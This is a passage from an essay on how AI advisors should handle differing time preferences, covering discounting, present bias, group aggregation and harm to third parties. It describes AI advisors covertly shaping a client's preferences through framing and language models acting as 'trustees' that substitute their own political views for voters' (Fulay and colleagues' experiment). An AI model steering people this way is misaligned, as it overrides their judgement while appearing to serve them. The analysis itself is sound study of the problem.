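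In *Time Biases* (2018), the philosopher Meghan Sullivan argues that favouring the near future is irrational. She thinks a rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, and that people who discount their own future predictably end up with worse lives. A defender of the householder could reply that "worse" assumes every year counts equally, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Craig Callender questions the standard assumption that exponential discounting is the only rational kind. If he is right, even reversing one's plans isn't necessarily irrational.

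Parfit's position may also give an advisor reason to intervene. He imagined a boy who takes up smoking and hardly cares that it may cause him great suffering 50 years later. Parfit thought that if the boy's later self is in some respects like another person, harming that self may be morally wrong, even if it isn't irrational. Others could then have more reason to stop him, because he could no longer claim that the harm concerned only himself. So an advisor that accepts Parfit's defence of the householder's rationality must also take seriously the idea that she has obligations to her future self.

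Philosophers have not settled this dispute. An advisor can tell the householder that she has multiplied two numbers wrongly, but it has no comparable basis for calling a steady 7% an error. It has a stronger basis for pointing out that she is about to abandon a plan she made last week.

### The authority of the long-run self

Many economists who study present bias judge a person's welfare with β set to 1, which treats the preferences people have when planning ahead as their true ones. Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden argue that psychology gives evidence only of a person who wants different things at different times, not of a rational person inside an impulsive one.

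One argument for the planning self is that more of the person's selves agree with it. Someone facing the task with a burden of 8 and a benefit of 10 wants to do it on every day except the day she has to. But her selves on those other days don't have to do the task, so they may not judge fairly. Brink's point about compensation weakens this objection, since the self who does the task lives on to enjoy the benefit the next day, but it helps less when the benefit is 30 years away.

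The planner may also be wrong. Suppose someone resolves in December to go running at 5 a.m. and expects each run to cause her 8 units of discomfort. On the first icy morning she discovers that it causes 11. She should stay in bed whatever her β, because the benefit of the run is only 10. Her change of mind looks exactly like present bias, but it comes from better information. An advisor that held her to the original plan would make her worse off by the standards of both selves.

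Some people are too patient, like the respondent in *AI Financial Advice* who struggled to justify spending on enjoyment. An advisor that always favored the long term would have reinforced the habit this person wanted to break.

*Humans are not agents*, a forum post about the control of AI systems, describes a harder case. Someone prefers not to live past 100, but every year she wants to live until the next one. Her long-term preference is for death and her short-term preference is for life, so it is far from obvious that the long-term one deserves priority. She has no settled view on which of the two she would rather act on, so the natural solution of asking her would not resolve the conflict. She will permanently adopt the view of whichever of two philosophers she meets first, which means that whoever arranges the meeting will decide what she prefers.

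An AI advisor could often be in the position of the person who arranges that meeting. It may make a client patient if it opens a conversation about pensions by describing poverty in old age, or impatient if it opens with friends who died before they could retire. In either case, the advisor could later report truthfully that it was respecting her considered preferences.

### An experiment with simulated voters

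Fulay and colleagues tested how language models' votes change when they switch from delegate to trustee. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans with varied backgrounds, and four models then voted on policy proposals on behalf of each one. Ten of the proposals were contested, such as raising the minimum wage and increasing immigration. Five covered topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. Each proposal had a second version, reworded so that a "yes" vote meant the opposite.

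As a delegate, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it voted in three steps:

1. It estimated the voter's wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100 in each of six five-year periods, first for a "yes" vote and then for a "no" vote.
2. The researchers multiplied the scores by a discount factor α for each period of delay and added them up: u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅.
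3. The option with the higher total got the vote.

Suppose a policy would lower the voter's score by 20 points in the first five-year period and raise it by 5 points in each of the next five. With α at 1, the gains exceed the loss by 5 points, so the trustee votes for the policy. With α at 0.9, equivalent to a discount rate of about 2.1% a year, the gains fall short by 1.6 points, so the trustee votes against it. The researchers also tried a simpler version in which the model gave one short-term and one long-term score, and they varied the weight on each.

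They then asked each model for its own view of every proposal, with no voter in the prompt. The table shows how often the votes on contested proposals matched this default view.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, weighted towards the long term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On the topics where experts agree, long-term trustees generally moved towards the experts' views. For example, average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts slightly less often as a trustee, mainly because its answers about modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

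The closer agreement with experts is weaker evidence for trustees than it looks, because every model's default view already matched the experts' on all five of these topics. A model that ignored the voter and moved towards its default view would have produced the same improvement. To show that reasoning about long-term interests leads to better decisions, researchers would need topics on which the experts agree and the model's default view is wrong.

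Giving more weight to the future does not explain the whole shift either. The delegate predicted a vote and the trustee estimated someone's wellbeing, so their tasks would differ even if they covered the same period. People also vote for reasons other than their own wellbeing. A wealthy voter may support higher taxes because she thinks they are fair, and a trustee that counts only her interests would vote against her principles.

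The change was much larger for some voters than for others. On contested proposals, votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the models' defaults 19% of the time under delegates and 62% under long-term trustees, while the figure for Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. On the topics where experts agree, the share of Republicans' votes that matched the experts' view also rose, from 68% to 87%.

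These results weaken the usual defence of paternalism, which requires that anyone overriding a person's choice for her own good know what is good for her. A Republican who asked one of these models to look after her long-term interests would have received much of the model's politics along with any correction of her impatience. She would also have had trouble separating the two, because each vote came with a plausible estimate of her future wellbeing.

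We can't tell from the experiment whether either kind of vote served anyone's interests. The voters were imaginary, and a language model invented their preferences, so no real person could confirm the predictions or object to the outcome. The models are also old now, but the problem doesn't depend on a particular model. A model acting as a trustee has to judge where what someone wants differs from what is good for her, and when it has little evidence, it may rely on its own opinions.

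Private advice has the same gap. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from online forums about careers, friendship and the concerns of men and women, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. All three models tended to prefer options that favoured exploration and personal growth over those that favoured kindness and connection with others. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the order doesn't explain the preference. The models may have chosen well in many of these cases. But a trustee with this leaning could tell someone that her long-term interest lies in a job abroad when she would rather live near her parents, and it could tell thousands of other people the same.

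### Questioning the principal

An advisor can show the principal how the answer changes with her time preference and let her decide, instead of choosing between her two selves. This approach assumes that the advisor usually knows more about the facts, but that she has authority over how much her own later suffering should count. She can exercise that authority only if she can see when her time preference changes the answer.

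Suppose the householder's treatment would make her ill for 10 days now and spare her 40 days of illness in 30 years. The advisor could tell her that those 40 days equal 16 days now at a discount rate of 3% and 5 days at 7%. It could add that the treatment is worthwhile at any rate below 4.7%. She can then decide without knowing her exact rate, as long as she can tell whether it is above or below 4.7%.

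The advisor can also check for present bias by asking its principal whether she would book the same treatment for next spring. If she would, but refuses it today, the advisor can point this out and ask why. She may realise that she is putting it off, or she may explain that her daughter is getting married next week. A trustee that merely inferred a low β from her refusal would not learn her reason.

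This approach also has drawbacks. An advisor that displayed results for 0%, 1% and 3% would make patience look normal, while one that displayed 5%, 10% and 15% would make impatience look normal. Giving the undiscounted effects first and then the break-even rate could reduce this influence but not remove it, as the case of the two philosophers suggests. Many people also want a recommendation and would find a table of discount rates useless. The advisor can still make a recommendation and state its main assumption plainly, for example, "I've assumed that you mind being ill at 70 as much as being ill now."

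Questions can also turn into pressure. An advisor that keeps asking until it hears the patient answer is acting as a trustee, putting its own judgment ahead of the principal's. One clear challenge is enough for most choices. A second is reasonable when the stakes are high and the decision is hard to reverse, because avoiding a permanent mistake is worth a few minutes of annoyance. After that, the advisor should accept the principal's answer.

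### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, bears on this choice. The company revised it on 29 October 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

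OpenAI's revised Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns that a model that seeks only immediate approval is of little use in cases the user didn't foresee, and that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". This is close to the questioning approach, and it rules out the covert kind of trustee.

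Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model through hard cases. The angry email is one such example, since waiting an hour does the sender almost no harm and she will probably know by the next morning whether she was right. But the householder who refuses treatment may not regret it for 30 years, and by then it will be too late to change her mind.

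Anthropic relies more on character and judgement than on rules. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it asks Claude to consider users' "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, and warns against encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. This makes Claude sound more like a trustee. But Anthropic also considers paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and thinks that when a legal activity endangers only the person asking for help, Claude should generally "err on the side of their autonomy".

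The two companies' rules would probably lead to similar advice for the householder. Under either, a model could tell her that she may regret refusing the treatment, but should then accept her decision. Earlier in the conversation, though, a model that cares about her flourishing might bring up her later health without being asked, while one that starts from her intent might wait for a sign that she had overlooked it.

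Microsoft's draft code of conduct, released in September 2026, is meant to keep humans in control of very capable AI and to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). But keeping a person in control doesn't determine which of her conflicting plans should prevail. The ban on hidden reasoning is more useful here, because an advisor that set her β to 1 would have to disclose it.

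OpenAI has a further reason to be wary of trustees. Fulay and colleagues warn that if AI systems widely adopted this role, the companies that provide them would gain a great deal of power over people's decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the company's opposition to AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few" as a core reason for having a public specification. A published rule lets users see what role an advisor is supposed to play, but they would still need tests like those of Fulay and colleagues to find out whether it does.

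The developers' guidance on weighing harms doesn't set a discount rate. Anthropic's constitution lists considerations such as a harm's likelihood, severity and reversibility, how many people it affects and whether they have consented, but it doesn't list when the harm would occur. According to Newsroom America's summary, OpenAI asks its models to respect firm safety limits and account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, but an illness in 30 years can be as foreseeable as one next week. Consent matters most for the householder, because she can accept an early harm on her own behalf, while the water authority can't accept one for the people downstream.

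## What should an advisor do when its principals disagree about time?

The householder has the final say over how to weigh her own later illness, but a water authority has a board and a government has a cabinet, whose members rarely share a discount rate. Knowing which public they serve doesn't help much in choosing a rate, because people in the same country also differ in patience. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which differences within countries made up 86.5% of the variation in patience.

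Suppose half the authority's board discounts later injuries at 1% a year and the other half at 7%. The treatment will injure 10 people now and prevent N injuries in 30 years. The first half will accept it if N is above 13.5, and the second only if N is above 76. If N is 40, an advisor that tries to copy its principal has to both recommend and reject the treatment.

### Averaging rates and averaging factors

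Members weigh a later injury by its discount factor, so an advisor that wants to average their valuations must average the factors rather than the two rates, which average 4%. The *effective rate* is the single yearly rate that would produce the same average factor.

| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
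| 30 years | 0.742 | 0.131 | 0.437 | 2.8% |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 400 years | 0.019 | Almost 0 | 0.009 | 1.2% |

The effective discount rate starts close to 4% and falls towards 1%. The impatient half gives almost no weight to an injury a century away, so nearly all of the average comes from the patient half. If the treatment's benefit came in year 100, it would have to prevent 54 injuries to break even under averaged discount factors and 505 at a flat 4%.

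The gap is also large for real preferences. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, estimated the time preferences of 79,273 people and used each person's preferences to calculate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The average of those results was six times the result calculated from average preferences.

The economist Martin Weitzman explained the general pattern in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He showed that a planner who doesn't know which of several interest rates will prevail in the distant future should average the discount factors, weighted by probability, and that the effective rate then falls towards the lowest possible rate. The UK's declining rates rest on similar reasoning.

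### Disagreement and uncertainty

Weitzman's argument is about one planner's uncertainty, but he later applied the same averaging to a survey of 2,160 economists, whose recommended discount rates for climate projects ranged from −3% to 27%. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, point out that some economists may have taken his question to be about their ethical views on later generations, while others may have taken it as a request to forecast interest rates.

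If the answers are ethical views, asking more people gives a better picture of the disagreement but doesn't reduce it. If they are forecasts of one true rate, the errors partly cancel out, and each new forecast reduces the uncertainty. For unbiased and independent forecasts, the effective rate is roughly:

average forecast − ½ × σ² × H/n

Here σ is the typical size of a forecaster's error, H is the delay in years and n is the number of forecasters. Suppose that, of 100 independent forecasters, half forecast 1% and half forecast 7%, so σ is about 3 percentage points. Over 100 years, the effective rate is just under 4%. If the same 100 people were expressing values, the effective rate would be 1.7%.

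Real forecasters share data and methods, so their errors are not independent. Freeman and Groom therefore also considered the case where the whole survey contained no more information than 12 independent forecasts. Even then, the 400-year rate was 72% of the short-term rate. When they treated the answers as ethical views, it was 32%, and the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon was three times as high.

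An advisor should therefore ask the board members why they chose their discount rates. If the impatient half expects investments to return 7%, the advisor can bring evidence about returns and point out that an opportunity cost for money may not apply to injuries. But if they believe that a later injury matters less, forecasts won't resolve the disagreement.

### Why a group reverses its plans

Suppose the disagreement is about values, N is 20, and the board decides now whether to approve a treatment that would cause the 10 injuries in year 20 and prevent 20 in year 50. With averaged factors, the 10 injuries count as 5.4 and the 20 prevented injuries count as 6.4, so the board approves the treatment. When year 20 arrives, the injuries count as 10 and the prevented injuries count as 8.7, so the board cancels it.

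An authority that used a hyperbolic formula would reverse itself in the same way, but here no member is present-biased or has changed her mind. The patient half supports the treatment and the impatient half opposes it throughout. The patient half has most of the influence on the average when both effects are far away, and less as the effects get closer.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved that any method of combining preferences that respects unanimous choices is time inconsistent unless it follows a single member, or only members who share a discount factor. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) notes the same difficulty for a planner who sets a company's dividends for shareholders with different discount rates.

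A flat compromise rate of 4% would stop the board from reversing its plans, but it can lead the advisor to reject a plan that every member prefers. Suppose a new maintenance plan would cause 3 fewer injuries this year than the current one, 20 more in year 30 and 24 fewer in year 60. Switching to it is equivalent to preventing 1.4 injuries today at a discount rate of 1% and 0.8 at 7%, so every member prefers the new plan. At 4%, switching is equivalent to causing 0.9 injuries today, so an advisor using the compromise rate would reject it.

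Jackson and Yariv also asked laboratory participants to choose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the participants showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Millner and Heal (2016) object in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that the participants made only one-off choices. The experiment shows that participants treated near and distant delays differently, but not that they would have abandoned a plan once it was under way.

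### Pitis's theorem

The computer scientist Silviu Pitis proved a similar result for AI systems that serve several objectives or people. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, starts from four axioms:

1. **Rational choice under uncertainty.** Preferences meet the standard conditions for maximising expected value. For example, they don't go round in circles.
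2. **Dynamic consistency.** Whatever the group prefers today for tomorrow, it will still prefer tomorrow.
3. **Pareto indifference.** If every member is indifferent between two plans, so is the group.
4. **Technical conditions.** The method works for any combination of individual preferences, and every member can affect the result.

No method satisfies all four if the members' discount factors can differ. The first and third axioms imply that the group's value is a weighted sum of its members' values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. After one step, the members' own discounting multiplies the value of their futures by γ₁ and γ₂. Dynamic consistency allows the group only one factor, γ, so the following must both hold:

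w₁γ₁ = w₁γ

w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

That is possible only if γ₁ and γ₂ are equal. If they differ, no single reward that depends only on the current state and action can represent the group's preferences. The reward must also depend on what happened earlier.

Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two values:

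| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent will face the same table and choose to play again, so it will end up with the worst plan of the four.

### Keeping track of history

Pitis's remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from now on is worth 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work. The agent has to store only one extra number per objective. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an AI agent with several principals. The strategy that maximises their total welfare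 needs memory, but a simple form of counting is enough, and a computer can find the strategy efficiently.

An advisor to the water authority would have to record each member's discount rate and the year the board adopted its plan. If the two halves of the board start with equal weight, the impatient half's share will fall to 24% by year 20 and 5% by year 50. In year 20, the 20 prevented injuries will count as 11.9 against the 10 caused, so the advisor will recommend going ahead as planned.

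Whether that is fair depends on who is deciding. Millner and Heal show that shifting the weights in this way makes a group consistent. They imagine twins who each inherit half a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who gave them equal weight again at 70, instead of considering their history, would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find unjust.

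Their second example is a country whose successive generations decide how much oil to extract. The people deciding in 50 years will not have taken part in the original decision, and Millner and Heal expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh. A water board whose members serve for a few years is more like the country than the twins. Its members in year 50 would have good reason to ask why the advisor followed their predecessors' rule and gave their views 5% of the weight.

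Pitis recognises this problem and proposes *historical discounting*, which gradually replaces the inherited weights with fresh ones. In a version of his example where the agent comes to value occasional play, replacing the weights slowly gave the first decision-maker 97% of the value of her ideal plan and still let later preferences take over. He leaves open what discount factor the group itself should have, which he calls a normative question. He also notes that the impossibility would disappear if there were one objectively correct time preference. Those who accept the impartiality argument think the correct preference is zero, but an advisor that imposed it would no longer be copying its principals.

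### Four options for the water authority

Suppose the board has five members. Two discount at 1%, two at 7%, and the chair at 3%. The chair will accept the treatment if N is above 24. The treatment would start now, and N is 20.

The board could adopt a fixed official rate. At the UK Treasury's 1.5% for health, the treatment breaks even at about 16, so the advisor would recommend it, although three of the five members would refuse it. A fixed rate is predictable and prevents reversals. People may also accept a rate they wouldn't have chosen, as many of the experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues did. But like the 4% compromise, an official rate can lead the advisor to reject a plan that the whole board supports.

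Under majority rule, the chair has the deciding vote. The treatment fails by three votes to two at N = 20 and would pass by three to two at N = 40. The members would vote the same way in any later year, so the board wouldn't reverse itself. Majority rule runs into trouble when there are more than two plans. Here plan A is the current maintenance plan, plan B is the alternative that the 4% rate rejected, and plan C is a variation on it:

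| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries this year | Current level | 3 fewer | 4 fewer |
| Injuries in year 30 | Current level | 20 more | 20 more |
| Injuries in year 60 | Current level | 24 fewer | 19 fewer |
| Value at 1% | 0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Value at 3% | 0 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Value at 7% | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

B beats A by four votes to one, C beats B by three to two, and A beats C by three to two. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles are possible whenever no majority shares a discount factor and the range of plans is wide enough. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner, and an AI advisor that drafts the agenda would have that power.

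Principals can avoid the cycle by voting on one period at a time. Borissov, Pakhnin and Puppe (2017), in *On discounting and voting in a simple growth model*, find that there may then be a median voter whose choice wins majority support. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Discounting by committee*, compare such voting with averaging in a model where successive committees decide how fast to consume a public asset. Averaging committees know that their successors will undo their plans, so they save less than they would like. With the rates of pure time preference from the survey by Drupp and colleagues, voting produced the plan that someone with a rate of 0.53% would choose. In the simplest version of the model, averaging produced the plan of someone with a rate of 1.15%, and voting did better even by the averaging committees' own standard. In other versions, averaging could do better if the asset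 earned a high return.

Members who disagree about time can gain by bargaining. If the board were dividing money, the impatient members could take more now and the patient ones more later, as in the efficient allocations that Heal and Millner study in *Discounting under Disagreement*. Everyone shares the same reservoirs, so the members would have to trade decisions instead. The 7% members might agree to the treatment if it started in year 20 and the board also approved an emergency disinfectant that would prevent 3 injuries this year and cause 5 in year 30. This package is worth as much as preventing 0.4 injuries today to the 7% members and 3.3 to the 1% members, so it would pass by four votes to one.

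But the 7% members would get their side of the deal first. In year 20, they and the chair would have the votes to cancel the treatment, leaving the 1% members worse off than if they had never agreed. The deal would need a binding commitment, or at least an advisor that kept a record of it and reminded the board. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests taking turns as another way to satisfy people with different values. Taking turns could work for yearly budgets but is poorly suited to a single decision that nobody can undo.

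The advisor could also give separate advice for each rate. Every member should reject the treatment if N is below 13.5 and accept it if N is above 76, so their disagreement matters only between those values. At N = 20, the treatment is worthwhile at any rate below 2.3%, so the two more patient members should vote for it and the other three against it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues more generally that AI alignment must make disagreement visible.

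Separate advice doesn't produce a decision, but the board already has a procedure for making one, and its members are answerable for the result. An advisor that quietly averaged their preferences would replace that procedure with weights nobody had approved. It should use an average only if the board asks for one, and should then disclose the weights and warn that the board may later want to reverse the plan.

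## What limits apply when other people bear the early harm?

A water board can vote to settle its members' disagreement over how much to discount the future, but the people who live downstream have no vote. In the river version of the water case, the treatment discharges a chemical that injures 10 of them this year, and only the authority's customers receive the later benefit. Even if every board member used the same discount rate, that wouldn't entitle the board to injure people downstream.

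### The argument from authority

The main argument against mirroring in such a case has three premises:

1. People may trade their own present against their own future, because they bear the loss and enjoy the gain.
2. That authority doesn't extend to harms they impose on others.
3. Someone's time preference can justify a trade only if she has authority over what she is trading.

So a principal's patience or impatience can't by itself justify harming a third party. If an advisor applied the board's discount rate to the downstream injuries and recommended the treatment because the total came out positive, it would be treating the board's attitude to time as permission to harm other people.

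An advisor can't protect outsiders just by making its principal more patient. A more patient board is less likely to leave them a later harm, like the one from the cheap pipe lining, but more willing to injure them now for a later benefit.

The second premise is too strong, because some people have the authority to impose risks on others. Elected governments do so whenever they build roads or license medicines. Suppose the treatment's side effects fell on the authority's own million customers. The treatment would give each customer a 1-in-100,000 chance of injury this year and spare each a 4-in-100,000 chance of the same injury in 30 years. It would cause about 10 injuries now and prevent about 40 later, so any customer who expects to be there in 30 years and discounts at less than 4.7% would accept it for her own sake. The board could reasonably treat its customers' time preferences as a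 reason to go ahead. The people downstream, however, would face the early risk and get no benefit, so no discount rate would make the treatment attractive to them.

A majority vote doesn't justify disregarding harm to other people. Parfit asks separately whether a community is justified in caring less about later effects and whether its government should override a majority that does care less. He thinks a commitment to democracy helps answer only the second question. If a majority wanted to wage an aggressive war and cared nothing about the foreigners it would kill, the vote wouldn't show that the majority was right not to care.

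Parents have more authority over their children than any government has over its citizens. A mother may agree to a painful operation on her son's spine so that he can walk comfortably at 40. But she holds this authority for his benefit, and he is the one who both suffers the pain and gains from the operation. She should not refuse it just because she discounts her own future at 30% a year. She also may not have him injured to spare several strangers a worse injury later.

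A military commander may order soldiers into danger, and volunteers accepted this when they enlisted. He has no comparable authority over civilians on the other side. The law lets him harm them incidentally, within a limit that he didn't set and can't relax, however much he cares about the next century.

These cases call for a narrower second premise. Authority over other people's risks covers only the purpose for which it was granted, either by those people or through a fair procedure that includes them. This premise still supports the conclusion about the people downstream, because they gave the board no authority.

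The argument doesn't establish that harming them is always wrong. If the treatment would prevent 10,000 injuries, the board might justify it as the lesser evil. The board would then have to decide how much weight to give later injuries, and defend that weight with moral reasons the people downstream could assess, such as the impartiality argument or a theory of special obligations. Lloyd, who believes duties are stronger towards people nearer in time, leaves open whether the duty not to inflict harm weakens with time at the same rate as the duty to save. Some people he has asked think the duty not to inflict harm weakens faster.

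On his view, the early harm in the water case counts in full, while the duty to prevent the later one is weaker. Suppose the board may injure one person only to spare at least five. If the duty to save people in 30 years is 80% as strong as the duty to save people now, the treatment would have to prevent 63 injuries instead of 50. The same view makes it easier to justify a harm that comes after the benefit. Parfit had that case in mind when he denied that special relations let a government discount grave harms. Mogensen finds this objection unconvincing in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, so not all philosophers who defend discounting exempt grave harms from it.

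### Proportionality outside war

Once the board needs a justification that doesn't rest on its own time preference, just war theory is an obvious place to look. The people downstream have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm, so the relevant limit is wide proportionality, which covers harm to bystanders.

Suppose the authority's scientists give the treatment a 20% chance of working, and if it works it will prevent 100 injuries 30 years from now. On average, it prevents 20. At a discount rate of 3%, those 20 are worth about 8 injuries today, fewer than the 10 certain injuries now. The treatment therefore looks worthwhile only at rates below 2.3%, and a mirroring advisor would recommend whatever the board's rate implied.

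If wide proportionality requires five injuries prevented for each one caused, the treatment fails at any discount rate of zero or more. Even without discounting, it prevents only two injuries for each one it causes. The five-to-one figure comes from intuitions about killing in the trolley problem and may be too strict for injuries. But the treatment fails under any requirement above two to one, so the board doesn't have to agree on an exact figure.

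**Necessity.** Now suppose the authority could filter the discharge, cutting the early injuries from 10 to 1 without changing the treatment's chance of success.

| | Injuries now | Later injuries prevented, on average | Net benefit at 0% | Net benefit at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 20 | 10 | −1.8 |
| Filter | 1 | 20 | 19 | 7.2 |

The filter is better by nine injuries at any discount rate, because the later benefit is the same in both rows and cancels out. The unfiltered treatment therefore fails the necessity test whatever rate the board chooses. The board must still ask whether the filtered version is proportionate. For each injury it causes, the filtered version prevents 20 later ones, which count as about 8 when discounted at 3% and fewer than 3 at 7%.

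The discount rate can matter again if the alternative is less effective. If the filter cut the treatment's chance of success to 5%, using it would avoid 9 injuries now but fail to prevent 15 later. The board would then prefer the unfiltered version at any discount rate below 1.7%. Wide proportionality would still count against that choice, because preventing 15 injuries is a small benefit compared with inflicting another 9 on people who gain nothing.

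Necessity also has a place in civilian ethics. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) summarises six conditions that bioethicists place on overriding one moral principle for the sake of another. They include a realistic chance of success, the lack of a morally preferable alternative, the smallest possible infringement and impartial treatment of everyone affected. A board that discharged the chemical downstream because its voters live upstream would fail on impartiality as well as necessity. But Sanderson and colleagues point out that the conditions leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them, so two careful developers could reach different results.

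At least one AI developer has already written similar rules. *Apertus* (2025) includes the Swiss AI Charter, a set of principles for a language model that Swiss universities built together. Under the charter, when values conflict, the model should favour the least invasive option that achieves the essential objectives, and presume against irreversible actions. It should also reject solutions that merely move a problem to other times, places or populations, as the river discharge does. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, also lists proportionality and awareness of irreversibility under harm avoidance. A model may not follow such rules, but testing it on cases like the filter would be fairly easy.

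In war, few benefits can justify civilian deaths. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a Red Cross (ICRC) report on an expert meeting, cites an air warfare manual that excludes purely political, economic, social and moral gains. It also cites a legal scholar who would exclude even forcing the enemy to negotiate.

A shorter list of goods would change some civilian decisions too. Suppose the treatment also saves each of the authority's million customers £1 a year, and an economist values each injury at £1 million. After 10 years the savings would cancel out all 10 injuries, even if the treatment never prevented any. Most people would think a million small savings can't justify seriously injuring 10 outsiders.

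However, the military list is too narrow to copy because it excludes economic gains. Governments rightly accept some road deaths for the sake of trade and travel, and poverty shortens lives. But most people who face the risks of a road system also use it. Excluding economic gains makes most sense when the harm is serious and falls on a few people who will not share in those gains.

**Forward-looking accounting** needs little adjustment. If a pilot of the treatment has already injured six people downstream, the board should compare the further injuries and benefits expected from continuing, as under McMahan's Prospective View of war. It should also trust the scientists' next forecast less if the pilot injured more people than they predicted. The six still have a claim to compensation whether or not the project goes ahead.

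### Whether to distrust remote benefits

It is harder to decide whether an advisor should be as strict as the law about counting distant benefits. According to the Red Cross report, Britain's military manual requires an advantage to be identifiable and quantifiable, and rules out a "pious hope" of long-term improvement. The report adds that an attacker can hardly claim to anticipate an advantage that is very unlikely to occur. It gives no figure, so it is unclear whether a one-in-five chance would count.

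The first reason for distrust is that the benefit is speculative. The 10 early injuries are certain, but the scientists' 20% is an estimate that nobody can check for 30 years. On average, the treatment prevents more injuries than it causes only if the true chance is above 10%. If the true chance is 8%, the treatment will do more harm than good on average, even with no discounting.

The estimate may also be biased, like a commander's forecast that an attack will shorten the war. The advisor will probably take its figures from the authority and its scientists, who may want the treatment to go ahead. The people downstream may not know that anyone is considering it.

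An AI advisor can repeat the same error for many principals. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) point out in *The importance of AI character* that a modest effect in one conversation can be enormous across hundreds of millions of conversations. Suppose one model advises 1,000 water authorities and mistakes an 8% chance for 20% every time. If they all follow its advice, they will injure 10,000 people and prevent about 8,000 later injuries. A thousand human consultants would make different mistakes, and some would advise against the treatment.

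But the same arithmetic applies to excessive caution. If the true chance is 20% and the model estimates 8%, the 1,000 authorities will avoid 10,000 injuries now but fail to prevent 20,000 later. Repetition is therefore a reason to test a widely used advisor's forecasts more thoroughly. It is a reason for caution only to the extent that a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken approval, as is often the case when the early harm is irreversible.

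The most serious objection to distrusting remote benefits is that it would block good policies. Doctors vaccinate children of about 12 against HPV, a virus that causes most cervical cancers, and most of the cancers they prevent would have appeared decades later. Suppose a programme vaccinates a million children, causes 10 serious reactions this year and prevents 1,000 cancers in 30 years. Even at a discount rate of 7%, the 1,000 cancers count as about 131 today, or 13 for each reaction. A rule that ignored benefits 30 years away would block the programme, because only the 10 reactions would count.

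A weaker preference for the near term has the same effect to a lesser degree. Lloyd accepts that if we have stronger duties to people who are suffering now, screening and vaccination will look less attractive than treating today's patients.

The Swiss charter could also be misread here. It tells the model to avoid established harms before pursuing "speculative or uncertain benefits". Each vaccinated child in the example has only a 0.1% chance of being spared a cancer, so a careless reader would call the benefit uncertain. Yet the forecast of how many cancers would be prevented among the million children could be very reliable. The charter also includes a separate instruction to consider effects across generations, which suggests that it isn't meant to exclude such programmes.

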